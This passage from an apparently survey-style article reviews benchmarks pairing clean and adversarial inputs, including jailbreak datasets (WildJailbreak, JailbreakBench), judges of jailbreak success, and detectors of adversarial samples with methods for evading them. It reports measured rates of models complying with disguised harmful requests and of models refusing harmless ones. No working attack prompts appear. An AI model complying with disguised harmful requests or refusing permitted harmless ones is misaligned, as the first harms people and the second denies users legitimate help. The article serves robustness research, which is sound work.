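| A task, and the same task with edited wording | Give the same answer to both | The model depends on the exact wording |
| A harmful request in plain form, and in disguised form | Refuse both | The disguise gets past the model's safety training |
| A harmful request, and a harmless one that resembles it | Refuse the harmful one and answer the other | The model complies with harm or refuses needlessly |

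A plain request and a jailbreak that disguises it form an adversarial pair because the correct behaviour is the same for both. A request and a reworded version also form an adversarial pair if the meaning is unchanged. A harmful request and a harmless one form a contrast pair because the correct behaviour differs, as with film reviews that people edited to reverse the sentiment.

Strictly, a jailbreak succeeds only if the model refuses the plain request and complies with the disguised one. However, most studies divide successes by all requests, so their rates include requests the model would also have answered in plain form.

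### PromptRobust and edited instructions

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first called PromptBench, edited the instruction and left the material it applies to alone. For example, one instruction asks the model to classify a text as positive or negative, and the same instruction serves for 872 film-review sentences. The attack solves

max over δ ∈ C of Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y)

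Here P is the clean instruction, x is a text placed after it and y is the correct answer. The sum covers every text in the dataset, so the attack looks for one edit δ, within the constraints C, that does the most total damage. Each pair has two accuracy figures, one for the clean instruction and one for the edited one.

Zhu and colleagues used seven attacks. Six misspell words, replace them or add distracting text, and AdvGLUE also uses five of those six. For the seventh, they wrote instructions in six other languages and translated them into English, which produces new instructions that are less closely tied to any particular original.

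Seven attacks on each of 12 instructions produced 84 adversarial prompts per combination of dataset and model. Thirteen datasets and five models make 65 combinations, but two of the models gave meaningless output on four datasets, which leaves 57 combinations and 57 × 84 = 4,788 adversarial prompts. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of three, but the total is right.) The pairs aren't independent, because each clean instruction has seven adversarial versions.

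The score is the share of the original performance that the model loses:

performance drop rate = 1 − (score with edited instruction / score with clean instruction)

Replacing words lowered performance the most, by an average of 31% and 33% for the two methods. Misspellings lowered it by 17% and 21%, and added text by 11% and 12%. The effects varied widely, with some edits ruining an instruction and many changing nothing. For every attack, the standard deviation was about as large as the average drop or larger.

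Vicuna lost 69% of its performance on average and Llama 2 lost 51%, while ChatGPT lost 18% and GPT-4 only 8%. To avoid the cost of attacking GPT-4 directly, Zhu and colleagues gave it the instructions computed on ChatGPT. Such instructions transfer poorly between models. For example, word replacements computed on Vicuna lowered ChatGPT's performance by only 6%. GPT-4's 8% is therefore not comparable with ChatGPT's 18%, and the stored prompts are a weak test for a new model.

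The choice of instructions may slightly exaggerate the performance drops. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten instructions of each type and attacked the three that performed best. If some of those three did well by luck, almost any change of wording would have lowered their scores.

Five people compared 100 of the edited instructions with their originals, and on average accepted more than 85% as having the same meaning. They didn't review instructions with added text. They were fairly generous, accepting "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with". Zhu and colleagues report that leaving out the unacceptable instructions didn't change their conclusions.

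### AdvGLUE++ and newer surrogates

AdvGLUE++ keeps the instruction and edits the text that follows it. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, introduced it because the samples in AdvGLUE came from attacks on older models such as BERT. AdvGLUE++ starts from the same GLUE development sets and applies five word-level attacks to three chat models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B.

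| Samples | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean GLUE items | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 78.2% | 67.4% |
| AdvGLUE++, computed on Alpaca | 55.6% | 49.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, computed on Vicuna | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| AdvGLUE++, computed on StableVicuna | 63.3% | 59.7% |

AdvGLUE++ lowered accuracy far more than AdvGLUE did, possibly because its surrogate models resemble GPT models more closely. But part of the drop may come from invalid pairs. On QQP, which asks whether two questions are equivalent, GPT-4 scored 92.2% on AdvGLUE and 23.1% on the AdvGLUE++ samples generated using Alpaca, while guessing would give about 50%. Replacing a word in one of two equivalent questions can easily change its meaning, and GPT-4 would then be right to change its answer. AdvGLUE's annotators rejected more than half of the word-level samples they read, so it would be wise to have people label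 a subset of AdvGLUE++ before relying on its scores.

*DecodingTrust* takes its clean figures from the items that match AdvGLUE and uses them to calculate the drops on AdvGLUE++ too. The AdvGLUE++ drops therefore don't compare each adversarial text with its own original.

Even on these simple tasks, a model that responds in free text can give an answer that isn't among the options. GPT-4 sometimes called a review "neutral" when the only choices were positive and negative. GPT-3.5 gave unlisted answers to between 2% and 10% of AdvGLUE items, depending on the wording of the prompt. Strict scoring counts these answers as errors, although the attack hasn't led the model to the opposite answer.

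GPT-4 is the newest model in either study. *aiXamine* also runs AdvGLUE++, but the recent scores cited above are for AdvGLUE. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors still affected GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems, solved step by step, fell from 90% to 70% when the text contained swapped letters. These typos simulate ordinary mistakes and weren't tuned to the model, so the altered problems are closer to the corrupted images in ImageNet-C than to adversarial samples.

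### WildJailbreak's four kinds of request

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a training set that crosses plain and disguised requests with harmful and harmless ones.

| | Plain | Disguised | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50,050 | 82,728 | Refuse |
| Harmless | 50,050 | 78,706 | Answer |

Each of the 262,000 "pairs" reported in the paper is a prompt with a model reply. The clean and adversarial pairs are the plain requests matched with their disguised versions. There are more disguised requests than plain ones, so some plain requests must have more than one disguised version.

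GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful requests, which cover 13 categories of risk, and plain harmless requests that use similar words or touch on sensitive subjects. Language models then rewrote both kinds using tactics collected from logs of real conversations. For the harmful requests, two automatic filters discarded rewrites that were off topic or no longer risky. Human annotators did this checking for AdvGLUE, but here the validity of the harmful pairs depends on the filters' accuracy.

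Comparing a plain harmful request with its disguised version shows whether the disguise stops a model from refusing. More unusually, the design also includes harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which show whether a model has merely learned to refuse anything that looks like one.

WildTeaming trained versions of Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The table shows the share of harmful requests each version complied with and the share of harmless requests it refused.

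| Safety data added | Complied, plain harmful | Complied, disguised harmful | Refused, plain harmless | Refused, disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |

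The model trained only on harmful requests complied with 0.2% of the disguised harmful ones, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on all four kinds of request. On a test set of about 2,000, that is about 30 fewer failures. But it refused 136 of the 250 disguised harmless requests, while the model trained on all four kinds refused four. The two models refused plain harmless requests at similar rates, 8.8% and 10.0%, so testing on those alone would have missed most of the increase in refusals.

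Training on plain requests didn't carry over well to disguised ones. The model complied with 1.9% of plain harmful requests but 57.5% of disguised ones.

The plain and disguised columns use different requests. WildJailbreak's held-out test sets contain only disguised requests, so the plain ones come from two other benchmarks, HarmBench and XSTest. The model trained without safety data complied with 59.1% of the plain harmful requests, so the disguise may account for little of the 71.0% in the disguised column. Measuring the disguise's effect would require also testing the plain version of each disguised request.

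The disguised test requests came from the same process as the training data, so they are an easy test for a model trained on that data. A separate collection of jailbreaks written by people is better evidence. The model trained on all four kinds complied with 14.0% of those, compared with 66.0% for the model with no safety data. This is a large improvement, but 14.0% is still far above the 1.7% for the disguised requests.

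### JailbreakBench and its archive

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains a much smaller set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmful requests cover ten categories, such as fraud and malware. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of these requests and took the other 45 from earlier datasets. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a plan to run a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

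An archive supplies the disguised versions of the requests. For each submitted attack, it stores the attack's settings and threat model, along with the prompt, the target model's reply, the judge's verdict and the number of queries used, all linked to the original request. This covers most of what a paired dataset should contain, and users can run the stored prompts on other models. The archive started with four attacks on four models: Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

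The success rates depended heavily on the attack. On Llama 2, the four attacks succeeded on 0%, 0%, 3% and 90% of requests. One attack's prompts, computed on Vicuna, succeeded on 80% of requests there but on only 4% when transferred to GPT-4. A test with a single attack from the archive could therefore make a model look either robust or vulnerable. Chao and colleagues also ran the stored prompts against defended models, but they note that this gives only a lower bound on the success rate of an attack designed for the defence.

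Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. Llama 2's resistance to three of the attacks may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to refuse, which gave little protection against the fourth. JailbreakBench flags any model or defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, which is a lenient limit. However, some of these requests are borderline, and companies might reasonably disagree about whether to answer them.

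### Why scoring needs a judge

Checking whether a reply begins with a stock refusal phrase is quick but unreliable, because a model can avoid the phrase and still give no useful help, or apologise first and then comply. Reading every reply is slow, so most researchers use an automated judge, usually another language model. In JailbreakBench, the judge compares the reply with the original plain request, so a disguised prompt that has drifted to a harmless subject should not count as a success, even if the model answers it.

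To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, with about 95% agreement. They added 100 harmless examples and compared six judges with the experts' majority verdict. A false positive is a reply that the judge wrongly marks as a successful jailbreak. The last column, calculated from the error rates, gives the share of the 300 replies that each judge would mark as successful. The experts' figure was 110 out of 300, or 37%.

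| Judge | Agreement | False positives | False negatives | Marked as successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |

The same replies would give a success rate anywhere from 20% to 74%, depending on the judge. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B mainly because its parameters are public and won't change. It also agreed with the experts on one more reply than GPT-4 did. They don't allow attackers to use Llama-3-70B while developing their submissions, since attackers could otherwise tune their attacks to exploit its mistakes.

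If p is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports is

reported rate = (1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where FNR and FPR are the rates of false negatives and false positives. With the figures for Llama-3-70B, a true rate of 10% would appear as 20%, while a true rate of 80% would appear as 78%. Judge error therefore matters most for models that resist most attacks. But the formula can't simply be run backwards to correct published results. It implies that the judge would never report less than 11.6%, yet JailbreakBench reports 0% for several combinations of attack and model. The judge evidently makes few mistakes on flat refusals and more on ambiguous replies, so its error rates depend on the replies it sees.

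Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods on two other sets with human labels. Five of the methods ran on the same language model, so differences between those five came from their instructions and procedure. One set contains 330 replies, none of them refusals, of which people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. These counts follow from the scores that Mu reports:

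| Method | Marked as successful | Wrongly marked | Missed | Reported rate (true rate 22.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench's prompt | 85 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |

JailbreakBench's method gets the overall rate nearly right only because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. More than a third of the successes it reports are false, which matters to anyone comparing individual pairs or collecting successful prompts for an archive. JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It was the most accurate method on both sets, but its lead on the 330 replies is more convincing because they came with a rival method. The other set, on which it reached 92.3% agreement, comes from the paper that introduced JADES.

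The HarmBench classifier matched human judgments on 88.3% of replies in the dataset released with JADES, ten percentage points more than in Chao and colleagues' test. Much of the difference probably comes from the 100 harmless examples in the earlier test, on which the classifier gave many false positives, so a judge's published accuracy may not hold for kinds of replies other than those used to measure it.

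Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), a reply counts as a success in HarmBench only if it is a clear instance of the harmful behaviour, while the test in the JailJudge benchmark is whether the reply breaks its policy rules. A vague but willing answer could therefore count as a success under only one of these definitions. The choice of label can also determine whether a finding is statistically significant. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) scores disguised harmful requests with four labels, and the interval for one difference between groups of related models excludes zero under only one of the four labels.

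Researchers can reduce false positives by requiring several judges to agree, but they will also miss more real successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a harmful reply only if at least four of five judges confirm it. By this standard, the researchers obtained 1,315 harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from the newer Fable 5.1, which faced half as many families of attack. Current models can evidently still fail, and a newer version isn't always safer, so a stored score for one version is a poor guide to the next. However, the study isn't a fixed set of pairs, and these counts are not success rates.

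### Prompts that include images

When a prompt contains both an image and text, the clean and adversarial versions should differ in only one of them. If an attacker alters a photograph, the clean sample is the original photograph with the same request, not the request alone, for the same reason as with spoken jailbreaks.

AdvBench-Vision, from *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026), adds an ordinary picture from the internet to each harmful text request. It can show whether adding a picture makes a model more or less likely to comply, but the pictures are unaltered, so the dataset contains no pairs of clean and adversarial images.

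No public dataset seems to supply both versions of such prompts and have published scores for the newest models. This may be partly because research on images and research on language models developed separately. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that work on attacks using diffusion models had split into four largely disconnected tracks, each with its own threat models and benchmarks. A dataset that paired each of its harmful and harmless requests with both clean and altered images, similar to what WildJailbreak does for text, would let researchers distinguish a failure to refuse from a needless refusal caused by the image.

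## Datasets for detecting and identifying attacks

Researchers can also use pairs to train and test a detector, a separate model that predicts whether someone has altered an input. The detector gives each input a score and rejects those above a threshold. The correct output is "clean" for one input in each pair and "adversarial" for the other, regardless of what the inputs show. An attack labeller also identifies which attack altered the input. RAID's image detectors, by contrast, look for AI-generated images.

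### AUROC, EER and the cost of false alarms

Suppose a detector gives five clean samples scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five adversarial samples scores of 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. There are 25 ways to pick one sample of each kind, and the adversarial sample has the higher score in 22 of them. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one of the five clean samples and misses one of the five adversarial ones. Both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%.

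Neither score depends on a threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one. Avoiding all false alarms in the example requires a threshold above 0.70, at which the detector catches only three of the five attacks. False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million inputs are adversarial, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs raises 49,950 false alarms while catching at most 1,000 attacks. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommended reporting, at a minimum, the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean inputs trigger an alarm.

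A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless at a low false positive rate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested the detector from *Learning to Verify* on photographs of house numbers and got an AUROC of 0.715 against one attack. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 2.4% of those attacks, while flagging inputs at random would have caught 5%.

AUROC also compares every adversarial sample with every clean one, so it ignores which samples are paired. With pairs, a tester can compare each adversarial sample with its own original. Carlini and Wagner did this for a detector that measures how typical an image's internal features are of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored as more typical than its original 80% of the time, the opposite of what the detector assumes.

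### Choosing the clean half of a test set

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, observed that papers rarely discuss how to compose a test set for detectors. They used four word-level attacks on four classifiers and four text datasets, and stored the results because some attacks were slow (up to 44 hours for 5,000 film reviews). Their software can build a test set from this store in two ways:

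- Separate sources: take two groups of texts with no overlap. Attack the texts in one group that the model classifies correctly and keep the successes. Use the other group as clean samples.
- Same source: take one group of texts, attack it in the same way and keep the successes. Use the whole original group as clean samples.

The tester can use equal numbers of clean and adversarial samples if they come from separate sources, but if they come from the same source, the attack's success rate determines the ratio. The table shows how this choice affects results for Yoo and colleagues' own detector. The attack is Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, the target is BERT on IMDB film reviews, and the false positive rate is fixed at 10%.

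| Test set | Attacks caught | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources, about equal numbers | 98.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| Same source, few successful attacks | 98.8% | 98.6% | 73.7% |

F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the attacks caught, FP the false alarms and FN the attacks missed. The detector was equally good in both tests, but the second had about one adversarial sample for every nine clean ones, so false alarms made up a much larger share of its alarms. On the same-source sets, ordinary TextFooler gives an F1 of 93.2%. The detector caught slightly more of the stricter attack than of ordinary TextFooler (98.8% against 96.8%), although comparing F1 scores would suggest that the stricter attack is harder to detect.

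A test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial samples makes a detector look more useful than it would be where attacks are rare. If the two groups come from separate sources, the adversarial samples also have no clean counterparts, so a detector can tell the groups apart by differences unrelated to the attack. AdvSV's detector, for example, learned to recognise replayed sound. Drawing both groups at random from one dataset reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the adversarial half contains only texts that the model got right and the attack succeeded on, while the clean half contains texts of every kind. The same-source design also has this difference between the halves.

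Keeping only complete pairs solves that problem. In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020) generated 4,000 pairs per attack for each of three image datasets and evaluated only the pairs in which the model classified the clean image correctly and the attack succeeded. The clean and adversarial halves then show the same objects in the same numbers. But a detector in use also receives clean images that the classifier gets wrong, and it may well flag these as attacks, so the false alarm rate measured on complete pairs could be too low.

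Most test sets also leave out failed attacks. When Yoo and colleagues included them, detection got much worse for the two subtler attacks, which fail most often. They caution against concluding that those attacks are more sophisticated, because a failed attempt is sometimes nearly identical to the clean text.

### Why all versions of a source belong in one split

Splitting files at random into training and test sets can inflate the test score of a detector that learns from examples, because altered versions of the same original can end up in both sets. For example, if twelve attacks have each successfully altered the same film review and 60% of all files go into the training set, the chance that a given altered version has at least one of the other eleven there is over 99.99%. The detector can learn that this review is usually adversarial and then score well on the test without recognising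 any attack.

When a dataset has one clean and one adversarial version of each item, splitting a pair between the training and test sets can lower a detector's score instead of raising it. A detector that memorised the clean photograph in training may classify the altered version as clean in the test. *TCAB*, a collection of text attacks, avoids both problems by putting everything from one source text into the same split.

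### AdvCIFAR, AdvMNIST and AdvFashionMNIST

In *MetaAdvDet*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built three image sets from CIFAR-10, the MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) to test how well detectors handle new attacks. They used the CleverHans library to run fifteen attacks on three surrogate models for each set: a small network with four convolutional layers, ResNet-10 and ResNet-18.

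The published counts are for successful attacks on the small network. Excluding the attack reserved for validation, AdvCIFAR has about 618,000 adversarial training images, or about twelve for every clean one, so a detector trained on all of them could score well by labeling nearly every image adversarial. The attacks are also unevenly represented. In AdvMNIST's training set, 59,473 images come from NewtonFool and only 1,260 from SPSA.

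Ma and colleagues' main test uses nine attacks for training, five others for testing and one for validation. Similar attacks are meant to be in the same group, but EAD is in the test group even though it generalises the Carlini and Wagner image attack, which is in the training group.

The test attacks aren't completely unseen either. Before each test, the detector trains briefly on one or five adversarial samples from the new attack and an equal number of clean ones. This simulates a defender who has caught a few examples of a new attack. The table gives F1 after one adversarial sample and after five.

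| Detector | AdvCIFAR | AdvMNIST | AdvFashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAdvDet, trained to adapt to new attacks | 0.685, 0.791 | 0.987, 0.993 | 0.848, 0.944 |
| NeuralFP, checks for a secret fingerprint | 0.698, 0.700 | 0.780, 0.906 | 0.798, 0.817 |
| TransformDet, rotates the image | 0.662, 0.697 | 0.840, 0.904 | 0.712, 0.879 |
| Ordinary network, balanced training data | 0.536, 0.643 | 0.797, 0.808 | 0.744, 0.850 |

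These scores are easy to misread because Ma and colleagues count clean images as positives, whereas most papers count adversarial ones. If the test batches are half clean, as the training batches are, a detector that calls everything clean has an F1 of 0.667. On AdvCIFAR, none of the four detectors scored much higher than this after one example, and only MetaAdvDet clearly did after five. Results on the digits were far better, so a detector that works on MNIST may still fail on colour photographs.

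Other tests keep all the attacks in training but change the surrogate or the kind of image. When the AdvCIFAR attacks came from a different surrogate, MetaAdvDet scored between 0.83 and 0.85 after one example, so an unfamiliar surrogate lowered its score less than an unfamiliar attack did. MetaAdvDet transferred better from clothing to digits, scoring 0.956 after one example, than from digits to clothing, where it scored 0.799.

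### TCAB and naming the attack

Attackers often use whatever public tool is convenient, so a defender who can recognise the common tools learns something about who is attacking and how. *TCAB*, which was made for this task, has 1,504,607 successful attacks and their clean source texts, so users can also see which words changed.

The dataset's adversarial samples come from attacks on three classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each trained separately on six datasets, three for sentiment and three for abuse detection. The twelve attacks come from two public toolkits and include eleven distinct methods, since TextBugger appears in both. Each attack could make at most 500 queries per text. The attacks targeted only test texts that the classifier had labeled correctly and, for abuse, only toxic ones, since few attackers want harmless text to look toxic. They succeeded 61% of the time against XLNet,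 63% against BERT and 66% against RoBERTa.

All twelve attacks often succeeded on the same news-site comment, but it was rare for more than three to succeed on the same IMDB review. Several methods failed on nearly all texts over 1,000 words, so text length alone could help a labeller identify the attack.

In the table, the last two columns show the best baseline for attacks on RoBERTa, as accuracy averaged equally over the classes.

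| Source | Texts in source | Original label kept | Detecting an attack | Naming the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change tweets | 62,356 | 48.3% | 91.8% | 80.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 50,000 | 52.4% | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 68,221 | 50.7% | 92.8% | 65.8% |
| Wikipedia comments | 159,686 | 81.2% | 92.8% | 56.7% |
| Hatebase comments | 24,783 | 80.7% | 93.3% | 64.0% |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 1,804,874 | 81.3% | 90.5% | 64.2% |

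To check the labels, five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts for sentiment or toxicity on a five-point scale. The median rating matched the original label for about half of the texts rated for sentiment and four-fifths of those rated for toxicity. The workers didn't rate the unaltered texts, and a middling rating counted as a mismatch for texts labeled positive or negative, so some mismatches may come from texts that were unclear before they were altered.

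An attack that changes a text's meaning so that its original label no longer fits does less harm in a detection dataset than in a test of robustness, because the text has still been altered. But such an attack can be nearly impossible to detect. The attack that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" left an ordinary sentence, "the acting is enthusiastic", with no sign of an attack. Two other attacks on the same sentence produced the misspellings "amateirish" and "aateurish", which a detector can spot.

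The strongest baselines combine features from BERT with simpler ones, such as punctuation and unusual characters, and with the target classifier's outputs and gradients. Averaged over all datasets and classifiers, the baseline approach was 91.7% accurate at detecting an attack and 66.7% accurate at identifying which attack was used. Guessing among the eleven attacks and "clean" would be about 8% accurate.

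The labeller can assign only "clean" or one of the eleven known attacks, even to text from an unfamiliar attack. Drenkow and colleagues argue that detection should be treated as an open-ended problem for this reason, and they calibrate their detector on clean images alone. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.98, against 0.30 to 0.79 for two rival methods. However, they had modified the rivals to work without the attack samples those methods normally use, so the comparison favours a detector designed for that restriction.

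### Ten detectors in 2017

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works and how its makers trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or exact training data.
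- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters.

A fixed set made by attacking only the classifier can be used for the zero-knowledge test, in which the attacker doesn't know there is a detector. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even on this test, because their inventors had evaluated them on weak attacks. One detector, which reads a network's internal layers, caught 99% of samples from two simple attacks on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner tested it against their stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of samples and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

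Another detector worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a clean image are almost always exactly zero, while the attacks usually changed them slightly. The detector had in effect learned to check the border, and it found no difference on CIFAR-10, where images have no such border.

For a perfect-knowledge attack on a detector that is itself a network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. If the classifier has N classes with raw scores Z_F(x)ᵢ, and the detector's score Z_D(x) is positive for inputs it considers adversarial, the merged model's scores are

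G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ᵢ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

G outputs the extra class whenever the detector flags an input. An ordinary targeted attack that makes G output one of the first N classes therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. Against one detector that had caught about 98% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST, this attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

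All ten detectors failed against attackers with perfect knowledge of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The most resistant detector runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags inputs whose predictions vary. It caught 60% of the samples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed against it, but after they changed the loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times as large as on an unprotected network, though they were still too small to see.

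Attacks with limited knowledge often succeeded too. In one experiment, two copies of the same protected network were trained on different halves of the data, and one copy was attacked. The resulting samples fooled the other copy 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than in the same experiment without protection.

Evading a detector may degrade adversarial samples more in text. When Yoo and colleagues let an attacker target their detector's score directly, the attacks evaded the detector, but the sentences became less grammatical and strayed further from the original meaning. A person or another kind of detector might then notice them.

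### How researchers test detectors in 2026

Many recent papers still test detectors with standard attacks that target only the classifier, and report AUROC for each attack. *AEGIS* (2026) reports 96.1% for the one-step fast gradient sign method, 94.2% for PGD and 88.3% for geometric changes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports 0.880 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.982 for PGD. The fast gradient sign method was the easiest attack to detect in the first study and the hardest in the second, so how easy an attack is to detect depends on what the detector measures.

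Researchers still use old detection methods as baselines. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares its detector with six others, including the one from *MetaAdvDet* and three from 2017 and 2018. Alongside the usual scores, it reports an end-to-end accuracy, which counts a clean input as correct only if the detector lets it through and the classifier labels it correctly. This is closer to what a user of the whole system would experience, but it depends on the mix of clean and adversarial inputs.

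The clean samples need particular attention in datasets for models that take both images and text. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.942 for its detector on a pool of benign and adversarial prompts. The highest scores, 0.971 to 0.974, are for "direct queries", which appear to be undisguised harmful requests. If so, the detector is at least partly recognising harmful content rather than signs of an attack.

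Some researchers now test whether a detector still works in a new setting. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses three image sources, including the NIPS 2017 photographs and a set of medical images, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial test images. The study sets the detection threshold on clean images to target 2% false alarms. A simple comparison method was nearly perfect when training and test images came from the same source, but its precision fell to about 70% on average when the sources differed. If it still caught nearly every attack, it wrongly flagged about 43 of every 100 clean images.

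The study's own detector mostly kept both precision and recall above 90% on new sources. On new attacks, it did much worse when it used one layer of the model, but not when it used another. A defender facing an unknown attack wouldn't know which layer to pick. The samples are also small. With 100 clean images for setting the threshold, a 2% false alarm rate depends on about two of them.

Other researchers attack the detector as well. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, uses four such attacks on three datasets and repeats every experiment with three random seeds, for 2,700 results.

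Vashagh and Razavi-Far come closest to what Carlini and Wagner recommended. Their detector is a second classifier trained to recover the correct label from adversarial images. It flags an image when it assigns a low probability to the first classifier's answer. For each test, they collected 1,000 successful targeted attacks on images the first classifier had labeled correctly. The table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over three runs. The bypass rate is the share of these attacks that got past the detector at its normal setting.

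| Attack | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, used in training | 79.1% | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| APGD | 79.1% | 21.5% | 38.6% | 57.5% |
| AutoAttack, then refined with PGD | 79.2% | 21.5% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner style, L2 | 64.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |

The detector did better than four simpler detectors attacked in the same way, but more than half of the attacks still got past it. The second and third attacks counted as unseen in training, but they have the same limit of 8/255 per pixel value as PGD and search in much the same way, so the nearly identical results aren't surprising. The last attack limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each value, and almost all of its samples got past the detector.

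## What a fixed set can show about a defence

If a defended model gets a clean sample right and its adversarial version wrong, and the pair is valid, the defence has a weakness, regardless of later test results. If the model gets both right, the tester has learned only that this adversarial sample didn't work. An attacker might still find another alteration within the same budget that does.

Write R* for the accuracy of a model f under the worst permitted attack, and R for its accuracy on a fixed set. Then

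R* = (1/N) Σ min over δ ∈ S of 1(f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ) ≤ (1/N) Σ 1(f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ) = R

The minimum for an item is 1 only if the model is right for every permitted alteration of xᵢ. The stored sample x′ᵢ is one of those alterations, so no term on the left can exceed its counterpart on the right. A model that scores 38% on a fixed set therefore has a worst-case accuracy of at most 38% on those items, and possibly zero.

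The inequality holds only for samples within the limits of what the defence claims to resist. DAmageNet's samples contain changes of up to 25.5 brightness steps, so results on them cannot settle whether a defence resists changes of up to 8, as it promises. Invalid labels and judges that mistake harmless replies for jailbreaks also break the inequality, because both cause correct behaviour to be counted as failure.

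Upper bounds also can't show which of two defences is stronger. If one model scores 70% on a fixed set and another scores 64%, the first model's worst-case accuracy could be 10% and the second's 60%. A tester with several adversarial versions of each item can at least tighten the bounds by counting an item as correct only if the model gets every version right. A model that scores 60%, 65% and 70% on three versions might get all three right on only 45% of items, so the tester should report 45%.

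Certified methods supply the missing lower bound by proving that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that these bounds are often far too low, especially for models whose training didn't include the certification. When training does include it, the two bounds can be very close. One small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and a measured accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

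A fixed-set score doesn't measure average-case robustness either, because the alterations in an adversarial dataset weren't drawn at random from a stated distribution. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines average-case robustness as the probability that a model stays correct under an alteration drawn that way.

### Attacks designed for one defence

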